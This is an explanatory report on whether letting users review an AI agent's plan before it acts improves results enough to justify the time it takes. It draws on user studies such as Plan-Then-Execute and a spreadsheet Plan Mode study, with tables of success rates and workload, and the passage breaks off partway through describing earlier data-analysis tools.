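# Whether Reviewing an AI Agent's Plan Before It Acts Improves Results Enough to Repay the Time

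## What plan review is and what it is compared with

In plan review, an AI agent writes down the steps it proposes to take, and the user reads them and may edit, reject or approve them before the agent carries out any. Programming tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Cline offer this as "plan mode", and Microsoft has added a plan mode to Excel Copilot, its spreadsheet agent. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype that came before it.

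Reading a plan takes time on every task, including those the agent would have got right unaided. That time is worthwhile only when the reading leads to a better result or prevents a longer repair. The user could instead spend the time in other ways, such as approving actions one at a time or inspecting the finished work, so plan review has to do better than those alternatives as well as no review.

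### Agents, plans and actions

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) combined with the means to operate other software. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) defines an agent as an entity that perceives its context, makes decisions and then acts in response. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$. At step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ based on the user's goal $g$, the user's constraints $c$, the latest observation $o_t$ (such as a screenshot) and an internal state $h_t$ that it updates as it goes.

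In this notation, a user who reviews a plan can check the goal, the constraints and the intended order of work, but most of the observations do not exist yet because the agent has not opened the pages on which it will act. Some agents look around first. For example, Claude Code reads files and runs exploratory commands before it writes its plan. Even so, Chen and colleagues point out that windows change and permission prompts appear after the agent has formed a plan.

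An action is a single operation on other software, such as a click, a search or a payment. He and colleagues count one use of one tool as one action. A plan is the list of steps, usually in plain language, that the agent intends to turn into actions, and a step seldom matches exactly one action. The spreadsheet prototype limited its plans to seven steps of one sentence each, and the agent often made several edits for a single step. The agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* turned each main step into exactly one action, so when one of its plans put buying euros and selling dollars under the same main step, the agent carried out only the purchase. The researchers had taught participants the one-action rule beforehand, but someone who did not know it would find nothing wrong with that plan. The user approves a summary, which does not show the details the agent decides within each step.

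### One task under five arrangements

Suppose a user in London asks an agent to book a day trip to Amsterdam on 4 July, out in the morning and back in the evening, for under £200 in total, and to put the flights in the calendar. The agent produces this plan:

1. Search for morning flights from London to Amsterdam on 4 July.
2. Book the cheapest.
3. Search for evening flights from Amsterdam to London on 4 July.
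4. Book the cheapest.
5. Add both flights to the calendar.
6. Report the total price.

This is a flawed plan, meaning one that is likely to produce a wrong result if the agent follows it as written. The agent spends money in step 2 before confirming in step 3 that an affordable return flight exists. The user also didn't specify that "morning" meant landing by ten.

In an autonomous run, the agent plans and acts without asking the user anything until it finishes. The user types the request, goes away, and comes back to two bookings or to one booking and an error message. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that two web-browsing agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to be involved once a run had begun.

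Under plan review, the user sees the six lines above before the agent does anything. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name for web tasks and other computer work. Its user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and the agent runs nothing until the user accepts the plan. In the example above, the user might move the return search ahead of the first booking, add "landing by ten", approve the plan and leave.

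With step-by-step confirmation, the agent asks for approval of each action during the run. In He and colleagues' interface, the user sees the proposed action with its details filled in, and can let it proceed, send feedback for another attempt, or specify a different action by hand. Our six-line plan could easily generate a dozen such prompts if every click counts as an action.

A checkpoint is a chosen point during the run at which the agent stops and the user checks the work so far. Its value depends heavily on when it happens. In the flight task, the obvious time is just before the first payment, when a particular flight is on the screen.

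With an end check, the user inspects the result only after the agent has finished. This overlaps with the autonomous run, which means only that the agent does not stop. If the user accepts the bookings without reading them, the run is autonomous but has no end check.

The table shows what happens to three errors under these arrangements. The third is an execution error, in which the agent picks the wrong day in the airline's date selector.

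| Arrangement | Agent buys the outbound ticket before finding a return | Cheapest morning flight lands after ten | Agent selects 9 July instead of 4 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous run, result accepted unread | User finds out later, perhaps at the airport | Same | Same |
| Plan review | User can see it before any payment | User can see it, if "cheapest" brings the arrival time to mind | User cannot see it, because the plan is correct |
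| Step-by-step confirmation | User can see it only by thinking ahead at the payment prompt | User can see it when the agent proposes a flight | User can see it, if the prompt shows the date on the page |
| Checkpoint before the first payment | User can see it by asking where the return flight is | User can see it | User can see it |
| End check | User can see it after paying | User can see it after paying | User can see it after paying |

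The date error occurred in a travel-planning task described in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). The agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Reviewing the plan, however carefully, would not have caught the error. Confirming each step might not have caught it either, if the user had seen only the agent's description of its action and not the page itself.

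An agent can also depart from a sound plan more gradually. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose an instruction such as "draft, do not send" after dozens of intermediate steps. An agent could lose the £200 limit in the same way between the plan's approval and the second booking, and only a check during or after the run would find the error.

Real products mix these arrangements. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, when Claude Code presents a plan, the user can send it back with changes, approve it and review each edit individually, or approve it and let the agent run in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, screens the actions. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their prototype with a woman drawing up a household budget. She deletes an irrelevant category for debt payments from the plan, asks for a spending chart, runs the plan as far as step 4,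 looks at the spreadsheet and then lets the agent continue. Because she uses both plan review and a checkpoint, it would be hard to tell which one helped if her budget turned out well.

### What must hold for plan review to raise task success

Mozannar and colleagues offer four hypotheses about why planning together might pay:

- It can expose an ambiguity in the request before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong reading.
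- It lets users contribute what they already know. In their example the agent proposes to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, and the user knows that only the manufacturer's own site officially sells it.
- In some domains the user may simply be the better planner.
- A user who has seen the plan can watch the run less closely.

The last of these is more about the user's attention than the result. The other three are reasons to expect a better plan, but a better plan doesn't always produce a better result. Four things have to be true for plan review to improve the result.

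Plan review can help only if the agent's first plan is sometimes flawed. If the agent had searched for both flights before booking either, and had asked about arrival times, the user would have gained nothing from reading the plan's six correct lines.

When a plan has a flaw, the user must notice and fix it. This can be hard because a language model writes fluent, orderly plans whether or not they are right. In one task in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the user asked the agent to pay off a credit card but gave only the last five digits of its number. The plan included steps to look up the debt, transfer the money and check upcoming bills. It reads as complete, but it has no step to look up the full card number, which the agent needs to pay the right card.

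The user must also rarely damage sound plans. Someone who deletes a step that looks redundant, or replaces "4 July" with "Saturday", can add a mistake to a correct plan. These user-introduced errors matter more as agents get better. If nine plans in ten are sound, the user has nine chances to damage a sound plan for every chance to repair a flawed one.

Finally, the agent must carry out the repaired plan correctly. Another task in the same study, a week's trip to Japan, had a sound plan that included choosing an itinerary, but the agent chose the wrong one and booked hotels to match. The user's repair also adds nothing if the agent would have corrected the problem itself. For example, an agent that noticed mid-run that it should look for a return flight before paying would have reached the right result from the flawed plan.

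Plan review improves the result only when the plan has a flaw, the user fixes it, and the agent follows the corrected plan. The overall benefit can disappear if any one of these is unlikely, or if users introduce too many errors of their own.

### What to measure

Task success is whether the final result meets the task's requirements. He and colleagues call it execution accuracy and score it as right or wrong, ignoring harmless extras such as an unnecessary flight search. They also report a stricter score that requires an exact match with a reference sequence of actions, but a user who gets the correct tickets has no reason to care about the sequence. Some tasks can't be scored as simply right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues mention an agent that picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which was not clearly an error.

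Plan quality is a rating of the written plan against the task's requirements, separate from whether the run succeeds. The scale in *Plan-Then-Execute* runs from 1 to 5:

- 1: the plan does not cover the requirements.
- 2: it covers them but breaks the format, for instance by packing two actions into one step.
- 3: at least one intended action is the wrong one.
- 4: details are missing or wrong.
- 5: the plan covers everything and supplies every necessary detail.

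Zhou and colleagues divide error recovery into confirmation (noticing a mistake), diagnosis (locating it), correction, and redo (repeating the affected work). Their model assigns a time to each stage and adds the four together. Keeping these times separate helps in judging plan review, because the user does the first three stages and the agent does the last.

That split leads to two measures of time. Attention time is the minutes the user spends reading, editing, checking and correcting. Elapsed time runs from the request to the accepted result and includes any waiting by the user or the agent. Say the flight plan takes two minutes to read and fix, and the agent then works for eight. If the user is at lunch for the first forty minutes after the plan appears, attention time is still two minutes, but elapsed time is fifty (ignoring any final check). An agent that stops for review can therefore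 take little of the user's attention and still be very slow. Which measure matters depends on whether anyone is waiting for the tickets.

Workload is how demanding the user finds the process. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Two minutes of checking card numbers may well tire a person more than two minutes of glancing at a progress bar.

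Approval does not belong on this list, because users make the same click whether or not they have studied the plan. In Claude Code, a single keyboard shortcut is enough. Satisfaction is useful to know for other reasons, but a user can enjoy feeling in control and still end up with a ticket for the wrong day. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the finished workbooks and the users' impressions as separate research questions. A higher plan rating is more relevant, but the plan for the Japan trip got full marks and the trip still had the wrong hotels.

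### Which comparisons answer the question

A fair test gives the same tasks to the same agent, running on the same model, and changes only whether the user reviews the plan. He and colleagues come close to this. They varied user involvement in planning and in execution separately, which made four groups. Comparing the group that edited plans and then let the agent run with the group that had no involvement in either stage shows the effect of plan review alone. Comparing the two groups that confirmed actions step by step, one with plan review and one without, shows what plan review adds when the user is going to check the actions anyway. Comparing full involvement with none cannot separate the effect of reviewing plans from that of confirming actions, because both change at once.

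The spreadsheet study also used the same model in both conditions, and each participant used both versions of the tool. But its baseline agent could not create or store a plan, while the plan mode offered a written plan, clarifying questions, direct editing and the option of running only part of the plan. Any difference in results therefore reflects all of these features together. Citing earlier research on coding, Kumar and colleagues note that writing a plan can improve a model's work even when nobody reads it, so a stricter control would be an agent that writes a plan and follows it without showing it to the user.

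Zhou and colleagues compare checkpoints with an end check, neither of which includes plan review. Their experiment is relevant to how much is lost when an error is found late, and plan review has to improve on that loss when the error is in the execution.

Usage logs from a live product are a poor substitute for any of these. People tend to switch plan review on for tasks they expect to go wrong, so the reviewed tasks may show more failures even if the review helped. The measured time should include both reading the plan and fixing mistakes afterwards. If timing starts only when the user approves the plan, review seems to take less time than it does. The autonomous run does too if timing stops when the agent finishes, because that leaves out the hour spent getting a refund for the 9 July ticket.

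## The controlled experiment on plan review and full autonomy

The most direct evidence on plan review comes from the 2025 experiment with four groups described above. *Plan-Then-Execute* gave 248 people the same six everyday tasks and the same agent. The agent got 47% of the tasks right when people edited the plan and then let it run alone, compared with 54% when nobody intervened. Plan review together with step-by-step confirmation did best, at 56%, but its two-point lead over the autonomous run could easily be chance.

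These averages are a poor guide to any particular use of plan review because they combine one task where editing could fix a flawed plan with others where the plan was already sound. The results for individual tasks are more useful.

### Four groups, six tasks and an old model

He and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- 63 people had no involvement. The agent planned and acted by itself.
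- 61 people could edit the plan, and the agent then ran without stopping.
- 64 people had to accept the plan as written, but approved or changed each action.
- 60 people did both.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. As of October 2026, the models behind current agents are far stronger, so a current agent is unlikely to fail as often as this one did, or in the same ways.

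The tasks came from UltraTool, a dataset for testing how well language models plan and use software tools. The researchers picked ten candidates, asked a small pilot group how risky each one felt, and kept six. The agent's first plan was flawed for three of them: exchanging currency, paying a credit card and booking a TV repair. It was correct for the other three: setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks with flawed plans all came from the riskier half of the pilot ratings and those with correct plans from the safer half, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a task that feels risky.

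All participants started from the same six plans. The agent carried them out live, using simulated banking, booking and alarm tools, so the same plan could succeed for one participant and fail for another.

People in the editing groups could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. A button opened a list of every action available to the agent, with the details each action needed. Before they began, a tutorial walked them through the example of checking a bank balance. The researchers also asked every participant whether they trusted the plan, so even those who could not edit it had a chance to read it. Because the groups differed only in whether they could change the plan, the experiment cannot show how much time reading a plan adds compared with never seeing one.

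He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. They dropped those who failed an attention check and four who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the agent's own plans counted as low quality, so the other low-quality plans must have come from these four people's edits. Excluding these participants makes plan review look slightly better than it was.

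### Success on the six tasks

The table gives execution accuracy, the share of people for whom the final result was correct.

| Task | Agent's first plan | No involvement | Plan review only | Step-by-step confirmation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Imperfect | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Credit card payment | Imperfect | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| TV repair | Imperfect | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
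| Alarms | Correct | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Flights | Correct | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Japan trip | Correct | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

For someone who wants to approve a plan and walk away, the relevant comparison is between the "no involvement" and "plan review only" columns. Plan review alone raised success on the currency task and lowered it on the other five. Even across the three tasks with imperfect plans, where review had something to repair, average success was lower with plan review alone (0.37) than without involvement (0.41).

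When users also confirmed each action, however, adding plan review raised the average from 0.53 to 0.56, with gains on all three tasks that had imperfect plans. One plausible reason is that users who had damaged the plan, or missed a flaw in it, could still override the wrong action when it appeared.

He and colleagues did not report any of the differences in the averages as significant. Their test of plan review, however, compared everyone who could edit the plan with everyone who could not. That puts 0.47 and 0.56 on one side and 0.54 and 0.53 on the other, so the loss without step-by-step confirmation and the gain with it nearly cancel out. A rough calculation for the narrower comparison is possible, because He and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.18 in the success rate. Taking that as the spread between participants in each group, the standard error of the difference between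 the "no involvement" and "plan review only" groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18^2}{63}+\frac{0.18^2}{61}} \approx 0.03$$

The drop from 0.54 to 0.47 is therefore about two standard errors. That is suggestive, but it would probably not meet the strict threshold (p < 0.0125) that He and colleagues set because they were testing four hypotheses. They also chose the sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could easily have missed a true gain or loss of a few points.

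The autonomous run scored higher on the stricter exact-match measure, with 0.53 against 0.46 to 0.48 for the other groups. He et al. attribute this to the measure counting harmless extra actions as errors.

### The currency task, where editing helped

In the currency task, the customer supplies an account number and password, and asks to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent wrote a plan with two main steps. Step 1 was to log in. Step 2, "conduct foreign exchange transactions", contained the purchase (2.1) and the sale (2.2). Each had its own sub-steps, including a check of the dollar balance before the sale.

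The agent took only one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. Nobody got a correct result without plan editing.

Users could make this small repair by clicking the "split step" button beside 2.2. The interface then made the sale a separate main step, renumbered the sub-steps and left a blank line for a new heading. With three main steps, the agent could take three actions. The success rate rose to 0.10 among people who only reviewed the plan and 0.13 among people who also confirmed actions, or about 14 of 121 people across both groups. He and colleagues found this increase significant.

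The missing sale is the experiment's clearest example of an error that only plan review could fix. During step-by-step confirmation, a user could approve the euro purchase, correct it or replace it with another action, but even a user who noticed the missing sale could not add a step for it.

This case is also rather artificial. The plan was complete and in a sensible order, and it failed only because the agent could take just one action per main step. The same wording would have worked for an agent that could take two. Although the tutorial had covered the rule, nearly nine in ten people who could edit the plan ended up with the wrong result. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user edits, which here would have shown a purchase but no sale.

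### The alarm task, where editing did harm

The alarm request was for 7:30 every weekday morning, except Thursday, when the alarm should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan had three main steps: set the weekday alarm, cancel Thursday's, and set a new one for Thursday evening. Each step matched one action, and the agent filled in the right times and days. Working on its own, the agent succeeded for about 60 of 63 people.

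When people could edit this plan and the agent then ran by itself, success fell from 0.95 to 0.75. That is about 15 failures among 61 people, where the autonomous run had 3 among 63. People who edited the plan and also confirmed each action did somewhat better, at 0.82. He and colleagues found that plan editing significantly lowered success on this task. (Why people alter a plan that needs no changes is the subject of a later section.)

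The edits themselves seem to have caused the harm. When He and colleagues excluded every case in which editing had lowered the alarm plan's rating, people who only reviewed the plan had a success rate of 0.94, almost exactly the rate for the untouched plan.

The 20-point loss on setting an alarm matters because many other tasks have the same structure. The agent was nearly always right, the user had little to add, and every edit the user made could introduce an error. An organisation that turned on plan review for all routine jobs of this kind would spend more time on them and might get worse results.

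### The Japan trip, where the error came after the plan

In the third task, plan review missed the point where things went wrong. The user wanted to leave for Japan on 1 October and return on 7 October, with six sights or activities on the way, a visit to the deer park in Nara on the 4th, and hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent's plan, which received the top rating, was to generate possible itineraries, select one, and book hotels to match.

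During execution, the planning tool returned more than one route. The agent usually picked route 1 and booked hotels for it, although only route 2 met the request. It succeeded for 4 of the 63 people who had no involvement and 2 of the 61 who reviewed only the plan. The plan reviewers could not choose between the routes because the routes did not exist when they read the plan.

The plan even included a sub-step for asking the user to choose a route, and a user who read it would reasonably have expected to make that choice later. But in the groups without step-by-step confirmation, the agent chose the route itself, so approving the plan did not guarantee that the user would be asked.

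Users who confirmed each action did see the selection, and success rose to 0.23 without plan review and 0.22 with it. This was the only task on which He and colleagues found that user involvement during execution significantly raised execution accuracy. Still, more than three-quarters of those users ended up with the wrong trip. To catch the error, they had to compare the proposed route with a long request, and many evidently approved it without checking carefully. The evidence supports having users check the route when it is chosen much more than having them check the plan, but it doesn't show that checking the route is reliable.

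### The remaining three tasks

The credit card task is harder to interpret. He and colleagues write in their appendix that the agent could not complete it correctly without the missing step to look up the full card number, yet they report a success rate of 0.78 for the untouched plan. If the results are right, the plan usually worked and was hardly flawed. Plan review would then have had much less to repair in this experiment than the even split between imperfect and correct plans suggests.

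In the TV repair task, the plan's supposed flaw was a final step to send the user the reservation number. The agent had no action for sending it, so it tried to carry out the step with an action it did have and requested the repair a second time. He and colleagues expected users to delete the step or override the extra action later. But the request had explicitly asked for the reservation number, so a careful reader who didn't check the list of available actions would have good reason to keep the step. Success fell from 0.44 to 0.36 with plan review alone and rose to 0.52 with both kinds of involvement, though He and colleagues found neither change significant.

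The flight plan had the same order of steps as the earlier Amsterdam example, but it got full marks here because the request set no limit on the total price. Whether a plan is flawed depends on the user's constraints, so a reviewer has to keep those in mind. On the flight task, the agent succeeded for 98% of people when it worked on its own and for 90% to 92% in the other three groups.

### What people did to the plans

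He and colleagues rated every edited plan on the five-point scale described earlier. The averages show more damage than repair.

| Task | Agent's plan | After plan review only | After plan review, in the group that also confirmed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
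| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Editing significantly improved the currency plan and significantly worsened the plans for TV repair, alarms, flights and Japan. It made no significant difference to the credit card plan. A plan rated 5 can only stay level or fall, so editing was likely to lower the ratings of the alarms, flights and Japan plans somewhat. This doesn't explain the decline in the TV repair plan, which had room to improve.

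The two editing groups used the same editing screen, but the alarm plan's score fell to 4.3 in one and only to 4.8 in the other. The difference could be chance, or people who confirmed actions may have learned from earlier tasks how the agent turned a step into an action, and then edited more carefully. If so, watching an agent work may be good training for reviewing its plans, although He and colleagues did not test this.

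Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 90 used the buttons for adding, deleting or splitting steps. Not counting rewording, the group made 703 changes across 726 reviewed plans: 394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits. Deleting a step also removed everything nested beneath it, and some participants asked for an undo button.

Splitting was the intended repair for the currency task alone, and only about 14 people got that task right. He and colleagues report the 126 splits as a total for all six tasks, which doesn't show how many were made in plans that didn't need them and how many were failed attempts to repair the currency plan.

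The people who confirmed actions intervened just as freely, and 114 of the 124 changed at least one action. They specified an action by hand 445 times, gave the agent feedback before an action 91 times, and gave it feedback afterwards 163 times. Even so, average success among those who had not edited the plan was 0.53, one point below the autonomous run. The number of interventions is therefore not evidence that a review step is working.

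### Better plans and better results

He and colleagues also grouped the runs by the plan's final rating. The agent succeeded in 1.8% of runs with a plan rated 1 or 2, 59% of those with a plan rated 3 or 4, and 66.7% of those with a plan rated 5.

These figures don't predict what happens when a user improves one particular plan, because each rating band consists largely of different tasks. Success rises from almost nothing for plans rated 2 to 66.7% for plans rated 5. But most plans rated 1 or 2 were for the currency exchange, which could not succeed until someone split the step. Plans rated 5 were mostly for alarms and flights, where the agent nearly always succeeded, mixed with plans for the Japan trip, where it nearly always failed. The 66.7% is therefore an average of easy and hard tasks.

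He and colleagues examined 717 runs whose plans had the top rating of 5 and found wrong results in 235 of them, about a third. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but filled in a detail incorrectly, such as the route number for Japan. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action, and in the remaining 2.6% it picked the wrong kind of action. Even a user who read these plans perfectly could not have prevented the failures by improving them, because the plans already had the highest possible rating.

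The count of 717 also gives a minimum for how often people spoiled a correct plan. The 127 people who couldn't edit plans account for 381 of these runs, three each, which leaves 336 for the people who could. Those who could edit started with 363 correct plans, so they brought at least 27 of them below the top rating. The true number is 27 plus however many repaired currency plans earned a 5, because each of those offsets one spoiled plan in the count.

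### The more favourable accuracy figures

*Plan-Then-Execute* reports a second set of accuracy results, in which plan review looks better. Average success is 0.50 with plan review alone, up from 0.47 in the first set, and 0.58 with both kinds of involvement, up from 0.56. Success on flights is 1.00 and 0.98, respectively. A reader who saw only these results could conclude that plan review does no harm when the plan is already correct.

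The improvement comes from selection. He and colleagues first removed every task on which the participant's edits had lowered the plan's quality, to isolate the effect of confirming actions. This was reasonable for their purpose, because a damaged plan would have obscured what happened during execution, but it excludes the harm that an evaluation of plan review needs to count. The groups that could not edit lost no cases, so their figures are the same in both sets.

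Nobody who is about to review a plan knows whether they will be among the people who damage it. The complete figures are the right ones for deciding whether to ask for a review. Even in the filtered results, plan review alone has a lower average than the autonomous run, 0.50 against 0.54. (The averages in this set are not simple means of the six task rows, which would give 0.53 for plan review alone and 0.59 for both. The filter removed different numbers of cases from different tasks, which probably explains the gap.)

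### Workload, confidence and trust

Editing plans made the work harder. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution significantly affected effort and how people rated their own performance. In follow-up tests, people involved in both stages reported a higher workload.

People who edited plans were also less confident in the planning, and people who confirmed actions were less confident in the execution. The group with no involvement was the most confident in both. Lower confidence might be good if it made people distrust flawed plans. To check, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as right if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower.

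Participants in every group answered correctly 50% or 51% of the time, the score they would get by trusting all six of the agent's original plans, three of which were correct. The results by task also suggest that people mostly believed the plans. In each group, between 75% and 97% of people judged correctly when the plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% did when it was imperfect. Being able to edit the plans did not make people better judges of them. One participant who found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

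People also struggled to judge the outcome of the hardest task, the Japan trip. The agent got it wrong for 94% of people who had no involvement, but only 37% of that group correctly judged whether to trust the execution. More than 80% of the written comments about the assistant were still positive, so user satisfaction would have been a very misleading measure of whether the agent had done its job in this experiment.

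### How far the results carry

The participants were crowd workers handling other people's errands, so they could only compare a plan with a written task. Nobody could recall preferring a certain airline or realise that they had phrased their own request badly. This matters because two of the reasons for expecting plan review to help depend on the user's own knowledge and intentions. Someone reviewing a plan for their own trip to Japan might notice much more.

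The stakes were also low. Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus five pence for each high-quality plan and correct result. All the banks, airlines and repair services were simulated, so a $12,000 payment to the wrong card cost nobody anything. People with real money at risk might read plans more closely, but this experiment can't be used to estimate how much more.

The workflow was also unusually rigid. Participants could not return to the plan once execution had begun, even if the first action revealed what was wrong with it. One participant said they would rather plan, test, observe the result and then revise. As alternatives, He and colleagues suggest letting people fix the plan and the execution together, or simulating a run first so that the user can see where to intervene. The findings apply to a single review at the start, and a tool that lets the user reopen the plan halfway through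 might do better.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about how much time plan review takes. He and colleagues did not analyse completion time as an outcome. They expected the study to take 30 minutes, and they paid the group with both plan review and step-by-step confirmation a bonus for an extra 10 minutes because those participants had spent longer. That is about 100 seconds for each of the six tasks. But this figure comes from a payment adjustment, covers both activities, and may include time spent learning a more complicated interface, so it can't show how long plan review alone takes.

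He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) released their data, code and interface, along with records of how people interacted with the agent, in *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"*. Other researchers could use these to extend the analysis or repeat the experiment with a newer model. As of October 2026, He and colleagues do not appear to have published such a replication. Gaole He's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), discusses user involvement with this kind of agent alongside research on how people rely on AI in multi-step decisions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question but does not repeat this experiment.

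## Plan review in spreadsheet, research and coding tools

In their experiment, He and colleagues used a model from 2023 and did not analyse completion time. In February 2026, Kumar and colleagues ran a spreadsheet study with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recorded how long people took with and without Plan Mode. People took longer with Plan Mode, but they made fewer corrections afterwards and preferred it. Their finished spreadsheets were much the same with or without it. Kumar and colleagues did not score the spreadsheets for correctness, so their study cannot show whether plan review raised task success.

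### Two modes and four open-ended tasks

The 24 participants came from an online platform for user studies. They all used spreadsheets regularly and knew how to write formulas, but almost none had worked with a spreadsheet agent before.

Half of the participants built two workbooks from scratch, a personal budget and a schedule. The other half used data supplied by the researchers to plan a holiday from a list of destinations and hotels and to choose a film to watch. Each person did one task in Plan Mode and the other in "Act Mode", where the agent starts editing as soon as it gets a request. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and modes. Participants had about 15 minutes per task, with a limit of 20, and thought aloud as they worked.

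Unlike the participants in the earlier experiment, these people worked from their own needs and tastes, so they could spot a plan that didn't suit them. For the same reason, nobody else can say whether the resulting budget was right.

### More conversation before the edits, less afterwards

The table gives the main results. A refinement turn is a turn where the participant asked for changes after seeing the agent's edits. A requirement is something the participant wanted from the workbook, such as an expense category or a way to filter the hotels.

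| Measure | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (average) | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Conversation turns (average) | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Refinement turns (average) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Tokens the agent produced (average) | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| New requirements (average) | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Further detail on existing requirements (average) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| "Very satisfied" with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
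| Spreadsheet "was what I was aiming for" | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Tasks took 1.6 minutes (about 18%) longer with Plan Mode. Participants used 0.8 fewer refinement turns but about 2.5 more turns of other kinds, mainly to answer questions and settle the plan. On tasks this short, the early conversation took more time than it saved. Kumar and colleagues did not test the time difference for significance, and with 24 participants it could be due to chance.

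They also did not separate the time users spent paying attention from the time they spent waiting for the agent. The agent produced about a third fewer tokens (the fragments of text a language model generates) in Plan Mode, so it may have worked for less of the session. If so, Plan Mode required more than 1.6 extra minutes of the user's attention.

Most of the extra conversation was about the agent's questions. The Plan Mode agent asked 99 clarifying questions across all sessions, and participants answered 88. On average, they stated 4.1 requirements per task in reply to a question and only 0.7 after seeing the plan. Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited its steps directly. Six ran part of the plan and then stopped to look, which amounts to a checkpoint.

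Any benefit from Plan Mode therefore probably came more from the questions than from reading the plan, and an agent can ask questions without presenting a plan. The 14 people who left the plan unchanged may have found nothing wrong with it, since they had just told the agent what they wanted. Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes.

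### The finished workbooks

Kumar and colleagues counted what the workbooks contained rather than scoring them. On the budget task, Act Mode workbooks had a median of 2.5 sheets and 10.5 tables, compared with 1.5 sheets and 4.5 tables for Plan Mode. Much of that difference came from how the agent divided the material into sheets and tables. When the researchers counted distinct kinds of content, such as savings goals or a comparison of planned and actual spending, the medians were 10.5 for Act Mode and 9 for Plan Mode. On the schedule task, the medians were 4.5 for Act Mode and 3 for Plan Mode, and many of the additions in Act Mode were instructions or other information about the workbook itself. Each median is based on only about six workbooks.

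In the holiday and film tasks, participants filtered or sorted by a median of 5 columns in Act Mode and 4.5 in Plan Mode. They tended to choose the same columns in both modes.

A budget with ten tables is not necessarily better than one with four, and either could contain a broken formula that these counts would not detect. The counts do show that Plan Mode did not lead people to make noticeably richer or more personal spreadsheets, even though they gave the agent more detail.

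Kumar and colleagues interpret the fewer refinements as a sign that Plan Mode helped people build spreadsheets closer to their goals. The participants' judgements do not support this, because almost equal numbers said that each mode had given them what they were aiming for. People may have refined less in Plan Mode because they had already stated most of their requirements. Kumar and colleagues attribute the saving in tokens to fewer refinements, but at least on the budget task the agent also built fewer tables, which may explain some of the saving.

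### Why people preferred Plan Mode anyway

After both tasks, participants chose between the two modes on 14 questions. They favoured Plan Mode for enjoyment, exploring ideas, expressing themselves and getting results worth the effort. They also found Plan Mode easier for telling the agent what they wanted and steering it. More people said that Act Mode had pushed them towards the tool's goals. One disadvantage of Plan Mode was that it drew more of their attention to the tool.

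Fourteen participants praised being able to edit or reorder the plan, but only two did so. Kumar and colleagues argue that the option is valuable even when nobody uses it, because it gives people a sense of control. That may justify offering an editable plan, but it only weakly supports making everyone stop and approve one.

The preference also depended on the task and the person. People creating workbooks strongly preferred Plan Mode on several questions where people analysing data were neutral or leaned towards Act Mode. Longer tasks also made Plan Mode more attractive. But the nine participants who gave the most requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more, perhaps because they had already answered the questions the agent would have asked. Seven people said that Act Mode made it easier or quicker to refine the work as they went.

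The way the sessions were run may explain some of the overall preference for Plan Mode. The tutorial demonstrated Plan Mode's special features, whereas Act Mode was a familiar chat window with little to demonstrate. Participants then filled in the questionnaire while explaining their answers to the researcher who had given the tutorial, and some may have wanted to be kind about the more elaborate tool.

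### Two earlier tools with editable plans

An earlier study of data analysis also found that people felt more in control without getting better results. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo:

- The "phasewise" tool was close to plan review. It showed the AI's assumptions about the data, then a list of steps, then the code, and the user could edit each before moving on.
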